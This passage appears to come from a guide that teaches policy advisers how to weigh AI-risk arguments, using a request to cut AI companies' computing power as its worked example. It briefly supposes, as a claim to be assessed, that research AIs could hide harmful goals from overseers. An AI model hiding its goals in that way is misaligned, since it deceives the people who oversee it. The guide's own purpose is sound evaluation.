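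For the second step, a range such as 2–10% is better than a single number, because the officials' own percentages were so extreme. An adviser who has never practiced giving probabilities could first answer ten factual questions with percentages and check the results. The probability should also refer to a specific event by a specific date, since "AI is dangerous" is too vague to assign a probability to.

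In the third step, the adviser writes the conclusion in one sentence and lists the claims it depends on. For Kokotajlo's request to redirect computing power, these might include that AI companies are close to automating research, that AIs that do research could hide harmful goals, and that cutting the computing power of American companies would not simply let a rival get there first. He never makes the last claim in his five-minute statement, but the request depends on it. Advisers who list only the claims an author defends will miss such gaps, so it helps to ask what an opponent would say the policy overlooks.

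The fourth step applies the checks for charts, hedges, objections and scenarios, though the adviser won't have time for all of them. A reasonable minimum is to check ten randomly chosen facts and the equation behind the most important chart, and to compare the wording with the stated probability once. A polished document can pass every check, especially if its author revised it with AI, so passing should raise the adviser's confidence only a little. Failing should lower it more, because the tournament evidence was better at identifying bad forecasts than at identifying the best ones.

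The fifth step is to ask people outside the office specific questions. Noveck (2025) told Congress about a system she built that let the public help US patent examiners. Asking people what they thought of an application produced general opinions, while asking whether they knew of a similar earlier invention produced information examiners could use. For the computing-power request, a vague question would be "Is Kokotajlo right?" A better one is "If OpenAI and Anthropic cut their research computing to 10%, which company would automate AI research first, and how much later?" If the supporter and the critic give different dates, the adviser knows what they disagree about.

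The adviser also chooses whom to ask, which can bias the result as easily as a one-sided panel can. One safeguard is to ask the supporter and the critic each to name the opponent they find hardest to answer. An office short on time can skip this step for a cheap policy that passes its threshold easily, but not for an expensive one that only just passes.

In the last step, the adviser writes a note of a few lines, such as "We put the chance of serious harm by 2035 at 5–10%. We support incident reporting and oppose a limit on computing power. We would reconsider if an outside investigation found an AI hiding its goals in normal use." The note protects the office from being swayed by the next vivid story, because a new case has to meet a condition listed in the note. It can also make the office too slow to respond, since real warnings may come in a form that nobody listed. Rereading the note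 on a set date, perhaps every six months, limits both problems if the date is in the legislator's calendar.
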